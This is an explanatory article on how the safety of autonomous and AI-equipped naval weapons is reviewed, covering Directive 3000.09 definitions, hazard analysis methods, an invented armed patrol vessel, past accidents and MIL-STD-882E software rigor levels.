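# How the safety of autonomous naval weapons is assessed before use

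## Autonomous naval weapons and the question put to safety reviewers

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ..." (DefenseScoop, 2023). To engage a target is to attack it. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which do not wait for that person before attacking. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. A missile that homes in on a ship selected by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous, regardless of how much computing it carries.

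A second wording, "by a human operator", is also in use and comes from the directive's first version, issued in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision dropped the word "human". Another revision is due. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), a report on a 16 September congressional hearing, still cites the 2023 text.

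Whether a weapon meets the definition depends on rules as well as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final call on each target. Just Security adds that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. A Pentagon official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* likewise denied that the department's AI selects or strikes targets on its own, although the same story describes new targeting doctrine, according to which future wars may require completely autonomous systems. An operator's consent that exists only as a rule is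 a safeguard that someone can drop or a bad radio link can defeat, so a safety reviewer has to work out what the machine would do in either case.

Uncrewed naval hardware is arriving quickly. The carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts left San Diego in late September 2026 with a large uncrewed surface vessel, a first for a US carrier group. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) cites a person familiar with the ship who identified it as the Seahawk, a 42-metre vessel built by the contractor Leidos. According to Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, the Navy has not identified the vessel or disclosed its payload, so it should not be described as armed. Boeing's Orca, an 85-foot uncrewed submarine, can lay mines covertly from a payload bay, and ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases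 at the Navy* (2026) reports plans to fund 16 of them through fiscal year 2031. In the spring, the company Saildrone unveiled a 52-metre uncrewed vessel with vertical-launch strike capability. Shephard Media's *We must end the mentality of ever larger platforms* (2026) lists it among several launches in a single week.

No public account shows that any of these three vessels is an autonomous weapon as the directive defines it. They are uncrewed craft that carry weapons or could carry them. Whether such a craft meets the definition depends largely on its software and on what it is permitted to do, and someone has to assess the software before that permission is granted.

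### The reviewers and the 2021 project

When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 text of the directive, it said the directive's purpose was to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The 2012 version, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, named causes of such failures including human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack. In the US Navy, the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA) judges the risk of particular weapons. It must understand how likely unwanted events are when AI is used in a weapon, robot or planning system, and it makes risk decisions on whether and how the fleet may use that system.

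In 2021 the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university, ran a year-long project on the guidance such decisions need, sponsored by the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division. Berzins led the project with two fellow computer scientists, Armon Barton and Joshua Kroll, and summarised it in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (2021). According to the project's poster, the team asked which factors are key to making sure that designers and developers of a weapon with AI deal with its safety, and what process would let someone understand how the design and development of a weapon might cause an unwanted event.

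The method was modest. The team searched the literature, then worked through earlier publications on AI hazards and their remedies in a research seminar of faculty and students. The students explored case studies of how well possible remedies work; seven of the eight were Navy or Marine Corps officers. A longer technical report followed, in which Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, named three families of technique that can support the evaluation:

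- software analysis, which examines the program and the way its developers built it;
- simulation environments, in which the program runs in an artificial world;
- "mathematical determinations", which include proving by logic or exhaustive computation that a model or program does what its designers require (mathematical verification, also called formal verification).

Reviewers use hazard analysis, the systematic search for what could go wrong, to decide where to apply these techniques. Tests and sea trials provide evidence from the real machine.

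The project team concluded that the state of the art in assessing the safety of systems with AI components was "not sufficient for Navy needs", and that several of the hazards had no effective remedy. This was a judgement of the knowledge published as of 2021. The team did not test any weapons and gave no failure rate for any system.

More recent evidence comes from the Pentagon's own programmes, though it is thin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials who work on ten military AI projects, out of more than 300. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the product continuously after deployment. The six reports of risk are not alarming in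 themselves, since a team that reports no risks may not have looked for them. The uncertainty about monitoring is more troubling, even allowing that some projects were at an early stage, because safety evidence about a learned system goes out of date, as discussed below.

Nearly all work on risk analysis treats risk as a function of the probability of an unwanted event and the severity of its consequences, and assumes that the probability stays constant over time. Berzins pointed out that this assumption fails for naval operations, because hostile action is far more likely in a war than in peacetime. The project team found no version of risk analysis that allowed for the difference. A reviewer who is asked how likely an event is should therefore ask what period the question covers.

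### An invented patrol vessel

An invented example, an armed uncrewed patrol vessel, makes the terms easier to remember. All its numbers are also invented. Four pieces of software on board matter.

The contact classifier is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted by training on examples. It uses radar and camera data to label each contact, meaning any vessel or object the sensors pick up, as hostile or civilian. The mission planner, which is also trained, decides where to patrol, which contacts to approach and when to call for fire. A collision-avoidance program keeps the vessel clear of other traffic. The release interlock, a short hand-written program between the planner and the gun, blocks every shot unless certain conditions hold. An operator ashore can override the vessel, but the vessel can act without waiting for the operator, so under the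 directive it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

Over its life the vessel sails 500 missions and meets 20 contacts on each, which makes 10,000 contacts. Ten of them are hostile.

The vessel's safety reviewers worry that it might fire outside the declared area, which is the stretch of sea where a commander has authorised it to fire. They also worry that it might fire on a civilian boat inside that area or collide with another vessel.

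An unwanted event, which US safety standards call a mishap, is an unintended occurrence that kills, injures or destroys. Sinking a hostile boat on orders is not a mishap, because the destruction is intended. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an unwanted event. If the classifier wrongly labels a trawler hostile, that label is a hazard, but it hurts nobody unless the planner calls for fire on the trawler and the interlock allows the shot. A faulty position fix is also a hazard, because it could put a shell outside the declared area even when every program on board works as designed. The distinction matters to reviewers because they can look for hazards and block them before there is a casualty.

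### What a learned component lacks

A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to check a program against. Kroll and Berzins distinguish extensional specifications, which give the output for each input, from intensional ones, which give the rules or methods of computation that the program must follow. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification (or a model, or a simulator) matches the real world and what its users intend. On the patrol vessel, an engineer who shows that the interlock blocks every shot beyond the stored boundary has verified the interlock. Someone still has to validate the boundary by making sure that the stored coordinates mark the area the commander had in mind.

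Both jobs get harder with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The developers of the contact classifier choose example contacts, label each one, and choose a training objective, which is a numerical score for how well the network's answers match the labels. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights until the score is good. Nobody writes down what the network should do with a boat that was not among the examples. Kroll and Berzins say that such a specification is implicit in the data set and the objective, and that nobody can read it there as a list of requirements.

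A classifier's score should not be treated as its specification. With the patrol vessel's invented figures, a classifier that labelled all 10,000 contacts civilian would be right 99.9 percent of the time and miss all ten hostile boats. Developers can fix this defect by making a missed hostile boat count for more in the score, but they then have to decide how many wrongly labelled civilians should count as much as one missed attacker. Whatever they decide, the score is still a total over many contacts and does not specify which ones the classifier may get wrong.

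Checking a program against the instruction "label civilian boats civilian and hostile boats hostile" requires a reliable test for "civilian" defined in terms of radar and camera data, even though any sailor would understand the instruction. Developers have no such test, which is why they use a neural network instead of programming the test directly. It is also why they have no specification to check the network against.

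Designers can close part of the gap by setting bounds from outside the learned component and arguing that anything it does within them is safe. The release interlock does roughly this job. Kroll and Berzins think this approach can support strong claims, but caution that these claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may not stay true.

They also disagree that hand-built systems are better in every respect. A hand-built system is easier to verify than a data-driven one because its designers chose rules that it can be checked against, but those rules can hide assumptions about the world that nobody examined. For example, the interlock's programmers may well have assumed that the satellite position is always right, and their code need not mention this. In a data-driven system, the choices about what to measure, and how, are easier to inspect.

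### Closed and open worlds

Some components can receive so few different inputs that a reviewer can test them all. A program that reads four yes-or-no signals, for example, has only sixteen possible combinations, which a reviewer can go through in an afternoon. A reviewer cannot test every image a camera might produce. Even a small grey image of 100 by 100 points, with 256 possible shades at each point, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long. A reviewer also cannot safely test a sample of images and assume that the network treats similar images alike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the September hearing that statistical AI can give substantially different outputs after relatively small changes in its inputs, Military Times reported.

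The possible images are finite, but nobody has a list of the things at sea that might produce them. Kroll and Berzins call a setting a closed world when the number and kinds of answers a system may have to give are naturally bounded, as when it checks whether the person at a gate is on a list of known staff. In an open world the answers are not bounded, as when the system has to identify a stranger. A classifier built to choose among a fixed number of categories will eventually encounter something that belongs to none of them, and it must then give a wrong answer unless its designers have provided for "none of the above". If the patrol vessel's developers trained its classifier on ferries, trawlers, yachts and attack craft without that option, it will label a raft full of refugees as one of the four. Even with the option, it is hard to bound how often the system will use it correctly.

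Reviewers respond by limiting their claims to an operating envelope, the conditions of place, weather, traffic and task for which they claim that the safety evidence holds. For the patrol vessel, this might be one strait, in daylight, in moderate seas, on routine patrol. The envelope somewhat limits what the vessel can encounter. It works well for conditions that an instrument can measure, such as wave height, because the vessel can detect that it has left the envelope and turn for home. It works badly for unfamiliar kinds of boat, because the vessel would have to recognise that a boat was unfamiliar to know that the evidence no longer applied. The envelope also needs dates, because fishermen buy new boats and adversaries change their disguises. For this reason, Kroll and Berzins hold that any claim to have validated a system's picture of the world must be tied to a period of time.

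Some of the patrol vessel's unwanted events can be specified much more exactly than others. Firing outside the declared area can be specified exactly because the area is a list of coordinates. The rule is that the interlock releases a shot only if the predicted point of impact, with a stated allowance for error, lies inside the boundary. Engineers can check the interlock's code against that rule in every case it covers. Validation must still establish whether the position fix is correct, whether the allowance is large enough, and whether somebody loaded the right area.

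No comparable rule exists for firing on a civilian boat. Whether a boat is civilian depends on who is aboard and what they are doing there, but the sensors register only its shape, speed and heading. An attacker in a fishing boat may look identical to a fisherman until the attack. Evidence about this event will therefore be largely statistical, and its quality will depend on how closely the boats in the tests match those in the strait.

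Collision is an intermediate case. A collision and a minimum distance are both easy to define, but whether the vessel can keep that distance depends partly on how other craft are steered, so the specification has to include assumptions about how fast they move and how sharply they turn.

Therefore, even if engineers proved the boundary rule correct, including every line of the interlock's code, a trawler fishing inside the declared area would be no safer.

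## Hazard analysis of weapons with AI components

The patrol vessel's reviewers need to list what could go wrong before they estimate how likely each event is. Leaving an event off the list has the same effect as giving it a likelihood of zero. Reviewers who start from numbers also tend to keep the events they have figures for, such as a failed radio, and omit the ones they don't, such as a fisherman raising a long pole in front of the camera. Analysts of a weapon usually reason both forward from each part of the system to the harm it could do and back from each harm to its causes.

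### Functions and subsystems

In functional hazard analysis, the analysts look at what the vessel does and ignore, for the moment, how it does it. They take four steps:

1. They list the vessel's functions: label contacts, choose which to approach, call for fire, release or block the shot, keep clear of traffic.
2. For each function they ask what follows if the vessel does not perform it, performs it wrongly, performs it at the wrong moment, or performs it when it should not.
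3. They follow each answer to the worst result that could credibly come of it and grade the severity. A death counts as catastrophic.
4. They record how much control the software has over that result, since control and severity together decide how much rigor the software needs.

The function "label contacts", for example, can fail in several ways. If the classifier gives a boat no label, the planner takes no action against it. If it labels an attacker civilian, the attacker may get through. If it labels a trawler hostile, the armed vessel may kill the trawler's crew. A late label can do as much damage as a wrong one, because a ferry may have moved into the line of fire where the attacker was.

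Subsystem hazard analysis examines the inside of each component and the connections between components. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, define it as the detailed analysis used to determine the level of rigor for software that matters to safety. On the patrol vessel, analysts would look at the messages that carry radar data to the classifier and labels to the planner. They might find that a garbled message can attach the label for contact 14 to contact 41. The function list would not have shown this error, because it records only that the vessel "labels contacts".

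### The sandbox study

Engineers developed functional hazard analysis and subsystem hazard analysis for software that people write by hand. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) applies both to learned components. Nagy and Sivapragasam did the work with their colleague Loren Edwards, and NOSSA paid for it. The team invented a programme, called a sandbox, and based its architecture and code on research under way at several naval commands.

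The sandbox scenario involves delivering packages, but it would fit two weapons converging on one target just as well. Two pickup trucks carry two identical robots part of the way to a recipient. The robots walk the rest and must hand over their packages at the same moment, because the recipient leaves after the first delivery and a late robot may then hand its package to a stranger. The packages are hazardous, so giving one to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The robots follow satellite waypoints from a trained mission planner until, at a set distance, an image-recognition network takes over and looks for the recipient's side profile. The developers trained this network largely on synthetic pictures with synthetic backgrounds.

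The team found no gap in functional hazard analysis as a way of deciding which functions matter. Delivery to the wrong person is catastrophic whether a neural network or a hand-written program identifies the person. However, the standard tasks used later to check critical code do not work on a trained network, so the team proposed adding three columns to the table.

In one column, a function scores a point if its developers built it from approximated data, such as simulations, and another if they built it from a sample of a larger population. A single point is enough to require special analysis. By this test, even a straight line fitted to sampled data counts as AI. This is broader than ordinary usage, but it makes sense for safety because the line can also be wrong about cases outside the sample. In the other two columns, developers must justify using AI at all and then justify letting it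 act without a check by a person or by conventional hardware or software. If no such check is possible, they must document the technique's weaknesses, the origin of the training data and whether an outsider will review it.

For the subsystem analysis, the team examined a small part of the mission planner, a simple statistical classifier that uses 17 attributes to choose among five prepared models. They identified that a learned function could become a hazard if corrupted data arrived through its interfaces or if its developers had gathered or organised the training data badly. They wrote six questions for each interface. Would corruption create variations on which the function needs training? Would that training take better data, or more of it? Would the variations affect the choice of algorithm? Could the developers find or make enough examples, and would the examples resemble the real corruption?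 Salt on the patrol vessel's camera lens illustrates the last two questions. Developers can easily blur pictures on a computer, but they would still have to show that the blur looks like the effect of salt.

These questions are useful, but the study is weak evidence that they work. When the team published the study, it had finished the designs but was still writing the software, and it drew partly on experience from other projects. The team reported no trial showing that analysts found more planted faults with the new tables than with the old ones.

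### A fault tree for the civilian boat

A fault tree shows how several small faults combine, which is hard to see in a table of functions that can run to hundreds of rows. The analysts put one unwanted event at the top and ask what could directly cause it. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one is enough, and with an AND gate if all must occur together. They then treat each cause the same way until they reach basic events they see no need to divide further.

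The student report *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) presents such trees for AI aids in air and missile defence. In one scenario, the AI on a destroyer has met only harmless surveillance drones and fails to recognise a small hostile swarm. An enemy could cause this by sending harmless swarms until the system has learned to ignore them. Another tree has the opposite mistake as its top event, an attack on a non-hostile swarm. The report states that this might not be a safety concern in itself and that the danger lies in retaliation. That is reasonable for drones with nobody aboard, but an attack on a non-hostile fishing boat would kill people, so analysts have to word the top event carefully.

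On the patrol vessel, the top event is that the gun fires on a civilian boat inside the declared area. Suppose, as an invented rule, that the planner calls for fire only after three hostile labels in a row. Any one of these branches leads to the top event:

- The vessel takes the boat for hostile. Four things must all happen: the classifier labels the boat hostile three times running, the planner calls for fire, the interlock finds its conditions met, and the operator does not override in time.
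- The vessel confuses two boats. A hostile boat and a civilian boat cross, the software swaps their labels, the planner calls for fire on the civilian boat, and the operator does not override in time.
- The gun fires without a call. An electrical or software fault releases a shot while the gun points at a civilian boat.

Analysts next look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. In the first branch, these sets do not include failure of the interlock, because the interlock checks only where a shot will land. Designers who had counted four barriers in that branch would find, without calculating any probabilities, that they had three.

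If two causes with probabilities *p* and *q* are independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of the other, the probability that both occur (AND gate) is *pq*, and the probability that at least one occurs (OR gate) is *p* + *q* − *pq*. The OR probability is close to *p* + *q* when *p* and *q* are both small.

Suppose the classifier wrongly labels a civilian boat hostile on one look in 100, and the vessel meets 9,990 civilian contacts in its life (all these figures are invented). The three looks come seconds apart, at the same boat in the same light, so if something about the boat caused an error on one look, it will probably cause an error on the next. If each later look is wrong nine times in ten when the look before it was wrong, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.0081, and the expected number of civilian boats with three hostile labels is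 about 81. If the looks were independent, the probability would be one in a million and the expected number about 0.01.

The two calculations use the same classifier and tree and differ only in the assumption of independence. Engineers can often defend that assumption for a worn relay, using records and the physics of wear. They rarely can for a learned component, because nobody knows in advance which feature of a boat causes the mistake or how many other looks, cameras or sister vessels share the weakness.

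### Unsafe control actions

Analysts usually build fault trees from failures and errors. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to also cover accidents in which every part works as intended but the combination is unsafe. In STPA, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, human or machine, with the commands each can give and the information each gets back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might act in these unsafe ways.

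The table does this for three commands on the patrol vessel. Each cell describes when the command, or its absence, could lead to a civilian boat being fired on.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner calls for fire | No danger to a civilian boat | The contact is a civilian boat | A civilian boat has crossed the line of fire since the planner chose its target | The call stands after the classifier has relabelled the contact civilian |
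| Operator overrides | The planner has called for fire on a civilian boat | No danger to a civilian boat, though an attacker may get through | The gun has already fired | The operator lifts the override while the old call still stands |
| Shore staff load the declared area | The old area stays in force after a fishing fleet has moved in | The new area covers a ferry route | The new area arrives while a call for fire is waiting | The area stays in force after the commander's authority has run out |

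A weapon can fire by mistake even when no component has failed, if its programmers and its operator mean different things by "override". For example, an operator might see that the planner has picked a trawler as a target, override the shot, and lift the override once the trawler has turned away. She believes that she cancelled the call for fire, but the software only held it back, so the gun fires. If analysts find this problem while the design is still on paper, they can easily fix it by requiring that an override cancel the call and that the planner make a new one before the gun can fire.

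STPA helps less with the cell in which the planner calls for fire on a civilian boat. That danger was already obvious, and drawing the controllers does not show which boats the classifier will misidentify. Kroll and Berzins suggest that STPA may need adapting to causes peculiar to AI. They say the same of failure mode and effects analysis, an older method in which engineers list how each part can fail and what would follow. They hypothesize that such system-safety methods are useful for AI, and say that someone should test this.

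### What past accidents add

Accidents reveal hazards that analysts might not have imagined. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near the Strait of Malacca. Ten sailors died, and repairs would cost an estimated $223 million. According to Kroll and Berzins, the bridge crew meant to slow down but did not realise that the controls for the ship's two propellers were no longer locked together, so they put the ship into a turn. They then lost time because they were unsure which of two consoles had control. STPA is the method most likely to have exposed the cause of this collision, which a fault tree built from component failures could easily have missed. Analysts who diagrammed two consoles that could each control the ship would have had to ask what each crew member believed about who was in control, and "reduce throttle" is unsafe when it reaches only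 one propeller.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry criticised the very broad criteria behind that classification, which had to cover missiles from many countries, and concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. A functional hazard analysis of "classify incoming missile" should have identified both errors, since mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile is an obvious way for that function to fail. A fault tree would have shown the less obvious problem that the Patriot crew, who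 were supposed to be a barrier against a wrong classification, relied heavily on the classification when deciding whether to fire.

The evidence on drone boats is weaker. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled in a US Navy test off California and that another had run into it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters relied on videos and on people familiar with the tests, who blamed software failures and human error. This evidence justifies putting both events on a hazard list but does not settle their causes. STPA would have been a natural way to find the towing hazard, since a throttle command that is harmless on open water can be dangerous under tow. Functional hazard analysis would be enough for the collision, since a reviewer would only need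 to ask what happens if the boat ahead stops and the one behind does not detect it.

Every method looks better in hindsight, because analysts who already know about the propellers will find them on any diagram. A fair test would be to give the designs to people who had never heard of the accidents.

### Handing control back to the operator

Nagy and Sivapragasam advise developers to put a person or a conventional device in a position to check the AI, which on paper makes a critical function less autonomous. But they also list the sailor who uses the weapon as a stakeholder, with the note "Assumes that AI system is safe; unaware of lack of safety rigor", and a sailor who assumes the AI is safe may not check it carefully.

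The Naval Postgraduate School project unexpectedly found a related problem. Berzins reports that loss of awareness at handover was a major cause of autopilot accidents in aircraft and cars. The autopilot detected conditions it could not manage and returned control to a person who had not been following events. Students on the project then found naval examples and pointed out that supervisors who seldom steer by hand gradually get worse at it. The person who takes over in an emergency therefore has less information, and probably less skill, than someone who had been steering all along.

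Kroll and Berzins retell the much-studied loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The airspeed sensors failed, which the aircraft could have survived. The autopilot disengaged, and the flight controls changed to a mode in which the software no longer limited how steeply the pilot could raise the nose relative to the airflow. He raised it too far and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles, so it came back when he correctly lowered the nose. The crew had read the change of mode correctly from the display and acknowledged it aloud, but they did not work out how to respond in the few minutes they had.

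Berzins's summary includes remedies for both effects. Supervisors should practise emergency recovery from many different failures while the automatic system handles routine conditions. Designers should add early warnings of unusual conditions, so that the supervisor can start paying attention before a crisis and the most experienced person available can take the controls. The project's researchers expected human supervision to remain the norm, because in 2021 they did not think AI would become trustworthy enough to control weapons alone in the foreseeable future.

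Practice during routine operation is sensible, provided that the drill does not distract from a real emergency. The early warnings are harder to provide, because the project did not know how to make an AI system warn of conditions that its training data do not cover well. The same summary lists this as an open research question. A crude warning system might also do harm by raising too many alarms. Before a 2009 collision on the Washington metro that killed nine people, the control system had warned dispatchers of a faulty track circuit, but they received about 8,000 such alarms a week and did not treat this one as unusual. If the patrol vessel warned of an unusual contact once in ten contacts (again an invented figure), its operator would get two warnings per mission and 1,000 over the vessel's life, during which only ten contacts would be hostile. Kroll and Berzins therefore recommend that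 safety assessors check whether false alarms are rare enough for operators to keep heeding the real ones.

### Incomplete lists and missing probabilities

No analyst can prove that a list of hazards is complete, because nobody has a full description of everything that could happen to the vessel at sea. Learned components add to the problem. In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a sister project at the same school, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) concluded that the root causes of AI failures in weapons decisions may be hard to detect, predict and prevent, partly because such systems behave in ways their designers did not intend. They recommended protections that do not depend on naming every cause, including inherently safe designs, safety reserves, and ways for a system to fail without doing harm. On the patrol vessel, for example, a gun that returns to a locked position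 whenever it loses contact with shore would protect against some hazards that nobody had listed.

Advocates of STPA go further and argue that analysts should stop attaching probabilities to such events and spend the time designing the hazards out. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but software does what it was built to do and causes accidents when its designers did not foresee the circumstances. A failure rate for software is therefore a guess about how often those circumstances will arise, and a new weapon has no accident record from which to estimate this. Leveson also argues that analysts who must produce a figure tend to leave out whatever they cannot quantify, such as confused operators and flawed requirements, and that these often cause accidents.

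Those who must rank risks can reply that they still have to choose which ones to address. A programme with money to fix 20 hazards gets little help from an unranked list of 200, and an official who accepts a risk needs some idea of its size. People who decline to state a probability still make a judgement about likelihood, but one that is harder for others to inspect. Cruz and colleagues called the risks of their hypothetical systems "unquantifiable" but still graded likelihood and impact from experience. They rated corrupt data a high risk and loss of power a low one, since backup supplies are common. Another team might grade these risks differently, but it could see where it disagreed.

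The reply is a good reason to rank hazards, but not to multiply guesses and report the product as a measurement. Even under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, the effort required for software depends on how much control the software has and how severe the result could be, not on a failure probability. The patrol vessel's reviewers could similarly rank the unsafe commands by severity and by the number of barriers against each, leaving out barriers that share a weakness. They could put figures on failures of the radio link and the gun's circuits, which have maintenance records. They should leave the tree's box for three wrong labels in a row without a number until somebody has tested the classifier on boats like those in the strait.

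## Software analysis and level of rigor

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), analysts take the severity from the hazard analysis and assign each software function to one of five control categories, based on how much it can do before anyone or anything can stop it. They combine the two into a software criticality index, where 1 is the most critical. The index determines the level of rigor, meaning the analysis and test tasks that the programme must carry out for that function. The table shows the results for functions that could kill someone.

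| Control category | What the software does | Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no safe way for anyone or anything to step in before harm | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard; or shows a warning on which an operator must act at once | 1 | As above | High |
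| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards in either case | 2 | As above, without analysis of code | Serious |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to prevent harm | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters to safety | 5 | None | Not applicable |

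Index 4, which requires only safety-specific testing, does not apply when someone could die. It covers less severe cases, such as influential software whose worst result is an injury that makes someone miss a day of work.

All four of the patrol vessel's programs have index 1. The release interlock is the simplest, but it is autonomous because if it wrongly allows a shot that will land outside the declared area, no later check stops the gun from firing, and the operator ashore may not have time to notice. The mission planner can call for fire on a civilian boat inside the area, which the interlock would not prevent. The planner is semi-autonomous if the vessel pauses after each call long enough for the operator to react, and autonomous otherwise. The collision-avoidance program gives the operator time to take over when other traffic is far away but not when it is close, so it is also autonomous.

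The classifier should share the planner's category, because the vessel acts on the classifier's labels without waiting for a person. The classifier's developers might claim category 3 because it only issues labels and moves no hardware. That would spare them the analysis of code. But category 3 also requires several independent safeguards, and three looks by the same classifier are not independent.

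"Semi-autonomous" means different things in Directive 3000.09 and MIL-STD-882E. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. Under the standard, semi-autonomous software acts by itself but leaves time for something to stop it. An autonomous weapon under the directive can therefore run on software that is semi-autonomous under the standard.

The matrix puts four such different programs in the same category, so it does not help reviewers choose between them. However, the Department of Defense warns that the matrix is not an assessment of risk. It also says that a low index number means more analysis and testing are needed, but does not imply that the design is unacceptable.

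### Why the standard prescribes work

The Department leaves out failure probabilities because the probability for a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Every copy of the interlock software fails on the same inputs, whereas relays wear out one at a time. Once programmers correct a fault, the old failure record is for a different version of the program.

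Prescribing effort does not ensure that a team analyses the right requirements. According to the Department, the tasks increase confidence that the software "will perform as specified" and reduce the number of things in the system that could contribute to a hazard. But if the specification for the interlock omits stale position fixes and nobody notices, a programme can complete every task at index 1 and still have an interlock that accepts a stale fix.

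If a programme never specifies index 1 work or leaves it undone, staff must document the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then chooses between paying for the work and preparing a formal assessment so that someone with the necessary authority can accept the High risk. Missing analysis therefore does not automatically keep the vessel in port. The rule is still a good one, because otherwise a programme could improve its rating by skipping the analysis. However, a manager who is short of time may seek acceptance of the risk because it is quicker than doing the analysis.

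The Pentagon amended the standard once, in September 2023. The amendment, Change 1, added a definition of civilian harm and put measures against such harm among the examples of requirements that a programme should identify and pass on to its suppliers (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The other changes Hales lists concern wording and format, and none alters the software tables. For the patrol vessel, Change 1 gives reviewers a better reason to demand a written requirement about civilian boats, but no new way to analyse the classifier.

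MIL-STD-882F, the planned successor to MIL-STD-882E, was still only a plan in October 2024. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the current text, and that the Air Force would prepare the new edition if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. 882F seems not to have appeared since. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) still lists Change 1 as current, and the Department of the Air Force's safety supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (May 2026) cites 882E for its definition of High risk.

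### Four ways to examine a program

MIL-STD-882E names the kinds of analysis but leaves the choice of technique largely to the programme. Four techniques account for much of the analysis. The interlock is short enough to illustrate what each can find.

In a code review, engineers who did not write the program compare it line by line with the specification and the hazard list, and record suspected defects. In an invented example, the interlock must keep every impact point at least 200 metres inside the boundary. A reviewer might notice that the programmer added the margin instead of subtracting it, so that the code accepts points up to 200 metres outside. Reviewers are good at catching this sort of mistake because they know what the rule is for. They are less good at catching timing faults, which involve several programs at once. They also often share the programmer's assumptions, and a reviewer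 who assumes that the satellite position is correct will not check what happens when it is wrong.

Static analysis automates part of code review by using a tool that examines the source code without running it. The tool works out what values each variable could take along each path through the program and lists the lines where something could go wrong, such as a division by zero, a number too large for its storage, or a value used before it has been set. This avoids errors caused by reviewer fatigue and covers paths that no test would reach. But the tool cannot check the code against the program's purpose. If a programmer mistypes a coordinate of the weapon's operating boundary, the code is still well formed and the tool reports nothing. Static tools also raise false alarms, and those designed to catch every error of a given kind often raise more of them. Static analysis overlaps with mathematical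 verification.

Structural coverage analysis checks how thoroughly the tests exercise the program. Engineers add counters to the program, run the whole test suite, and list the parts that no test exercised. The strictness of the check depends on what they count. Suppose the interlock releases a shot only if the impact point is inside the area, the commander's authority is still in force, and the operator has not overridden. Two tests are enough to exercise both outcomes, one that releases a shot and one that blocks it. A stricter measure, which aviation authorities expect for the most critical aircraft software, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and one for each condition in which only that condition is false.

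| Test | Inside area | Authority in force | No override | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Block |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Block |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Block |

If the programmer forgot the override, test 4 exposes the error because the gun fires. But if the specification omitted a fourth condition, such as a fresh position fix, the suite can reach full coverage without anyone noticing the omission, because coverage measures only how many of the existing lines the tests run.

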